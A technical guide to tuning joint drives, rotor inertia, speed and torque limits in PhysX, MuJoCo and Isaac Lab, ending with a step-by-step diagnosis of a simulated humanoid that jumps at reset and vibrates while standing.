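NVIDIA advises against letting ωh, a drive's natural frequency times the timestep, greatly exceed 1. PhysX's built-in drives are stable above that value on their own, so the limit matters because of how they interact with other constraints. A critically damped drive that uses the end-of-step state acts as if the joint's inertia were (1 + ωh)² times its real value, which is 4 times at ωh = 1 and 121 times at ωh = 10. At high ωh, the drive behaves almost like a rigid constraint, and when a contact requires the joint to move, the solver has to reconcile two nearly rigid constraints.

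For a single joint, ωh = 1 corresponds to a stiffness of I/h². With the forearm's inertia of 0.01 kg m², that is 400 N m/rad at 200 Hz but only 36 at 60 Hz. More TGS position iterations also help, because they shorten the interval that counts as h.

Lower stiffness makes a joint sag under load and follow its targets less closely. Adding a torque that cancels gravity restores much of the accuracy without a stiffer drive. NVIDIA also suggests limiting how quickly targets can change, since a distant target produces a large torque even at moderate gains.

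PhysX offers "acceleration drives", which scale their torque to the joint's inertia, so a user can set the natural frequency directly. However, the scaling leaves out mass that loads the joint only through a contact, which could be a severe problem for a standing humanoid. If the foot has an inertia of 0.01 kg m² and the drive has a natural frequency of 30 rad/s, each ankle gets a stiffness of about 9 N m/rad. Balancing a 35 kg body whose centre of mass is 0.7 m above the ankles takes at least 240 N m/rad from the two ankles together. Drives tuned for a foot in the air would therefore be far too weak for standing.

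Torque limits should come from the motor's data sheet. They can be checked against NVIDIA's warning about torques that change a joint's speed by close to 360 degrees per second in one timestep. For the forearm with a 5 ms timestep, a torque of 12.6 N m causes that change. A rotor that doubles the inertia raises this torque to 25 N m, so adding a missing rotor to the model may make a realistic torque limit safe.

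The rotor's inertia is easy to enter wrongly. Since version 3.7.0, MuJoCo has let users specify it on the motor, and the engine multiplies it by the square of the gear ratio. If someone enters 0.01 kg m² that has already been multiplied this way, and the ratio is 20, the joint gets 4 kg m². The simulation will probably be very stable, but the robot will hardly move.

NVIDIA says a joint-speed limit of 200 to 300 degrees per second is often generous enough for early training. That is 3.5 to 5.2 rad/s, but a fast leg joint might reach 20 rad/s, so leaving the limit in place could prevent running. Isaac Lab separates solver limits from motor-model limits through the settings `velocity_limit_sim` and `effort_limit_sim`, described in its *Release Notes*, so an engineer can loosen a solver limit without changing the modelled motor.

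Some robots, especially hands, have joints that must move together. PhysX's "mimic joint" forces one joint to follow another, which can conflict with motors and contacts when a finger presses on an object. NVIDIA recommends making the coupling slightly springy by setting its natural frequency and damping ratio. If ω is the natural frequency in radians per second and h is the timestep, ωh = 1 corresponds to 32 Hz at a 5 ms timestep. With a springy coupling, the joint that follows will lag a little under load, which may be realistic for a cable-driven finger but not for one with rigid gears.

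### Repairs and clamps

Raising a starting pose or adding a real rotor's inertia removes the cause of a fault, while caps on separating speed and joint speed only limit its effects. The caps help keep a training run going, but the policy can still exploit any energy gain that stays within them.

Suppose a 12 kg robot can trigger an overlap at any time, and the cap is 1 m/s. Each push can add as much as 6 J if it moves the whole body, and four such pushes supply enough energy for the robot to reach 2 m/s. The launches no longer look strange on video. With a cap of 0.3 m/s, the detector that Zhou and colleagues used would also miss them, because it ignores speed changes below 0.35 m/s. A joint-speed limit doesn't restrict the trunk, so the whole robot can still take off while its joints barely move.

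Two measurements show whether a clamp is hiding a fault. The first is the share of timesteps in which it acts. A clamp that never acts is harmless, but if it acts on every stride, the policy learns it as part of the physics. The second is how much the policy's score changes when the clamp is loosened, for example from 1 to 2 m/s. A noticeable change means the policy depends on the clamp or on the error it hides. A motor's real torque and speed limits, however, belong in the model permanently because the hardware has them too.

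### Repairing a humanoid that jumps and vibrates

Suppose a 35 kg humanoid in PhysX jumps 20 cm at every reset and then vibrates while standing. The simulation uses the TGS solver with a 5 ms timestep, four position iterations and one velocity iteration. The engineer turns off the policy, holds the joint targets fixed and loosens any artificial caps so that they can't mask a result. After each test, the engineer restores the old setting unless the change helped.

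1. **Start the robot 5 cm higher.** If it now lands without jumping, its feet were in the floor, and the higher pose is the repair. If its limbs jerk before the feet touch the ground, the cause is inside the robot.

2. **Turn off self-collision for one run.** If the jerk disappears, two links overlap. The engineer finds the pair by displaying the contacts, filters it or trims the shapes, and turns the other checks back on.

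3. **Set each joint's target to its starting angle.** If this stops the jerk, the drives were releasing energy stored at reset. Twelve leg joints with a stiffness of 100 N m/rad, each 0.3 rad from its target, hold 54 J, enough to lift the robot 16 cm. The solver didn't create that energy; the reset program did, by putting the joints and their targets in different places.

4. **Fix the trunk in the air.** This separates the causes of the vibration. If the legs still vibrate, go to the motors in step 5. If they hang still, the vibration needs ground contact, so go to step 6.

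5. **Add the missing rotor inertia, then lower the gains.** An ankle with a stiffness of 900 N m/rad and an inertia of 0.01 kg m² has ωh = 1.5. A rotor that contributes another 0.02 kg m² brings this down to 0.87. If the vibration stops, the gains can stay as they are. If not, the engineer lowers the stiffness and damping in separate runs, since too much damping can itself cause vibration when a program computes the torques outside the engine.

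6. **Raise the position iterations from 4 to 16.** The scene's limits must allow the new count. A clear improvement points to early stopping. If the vibration stays the same or gets worse, constraints are probably in conflict, and softer drives or coupled joints are more likely to help.

7. **Compare joint angles with joint velocities.** If the angles are steady and only the velocities are noisy, the robot may not be vibrating at all. The engineer applies outside forces on every iteration and, in a separate run, sets the velocity iterations to zero.

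8. **Halve the timestep.** If nothing else has worked and this does, some part of the robot is too fast for 5 ms. NVIDIA suggests then trying fewer position iterations, because the robot often stays stable and the saving offsets part of the extra computation.

Once the robot stands still, the engineer restores the caps, checks that they no longer act during normal motion, and repeats the energy balance with the policy running. A policy trained before the repair needs retraining or at least a new evaluation, because it may have learned to use the jump or to brace against the vibration.
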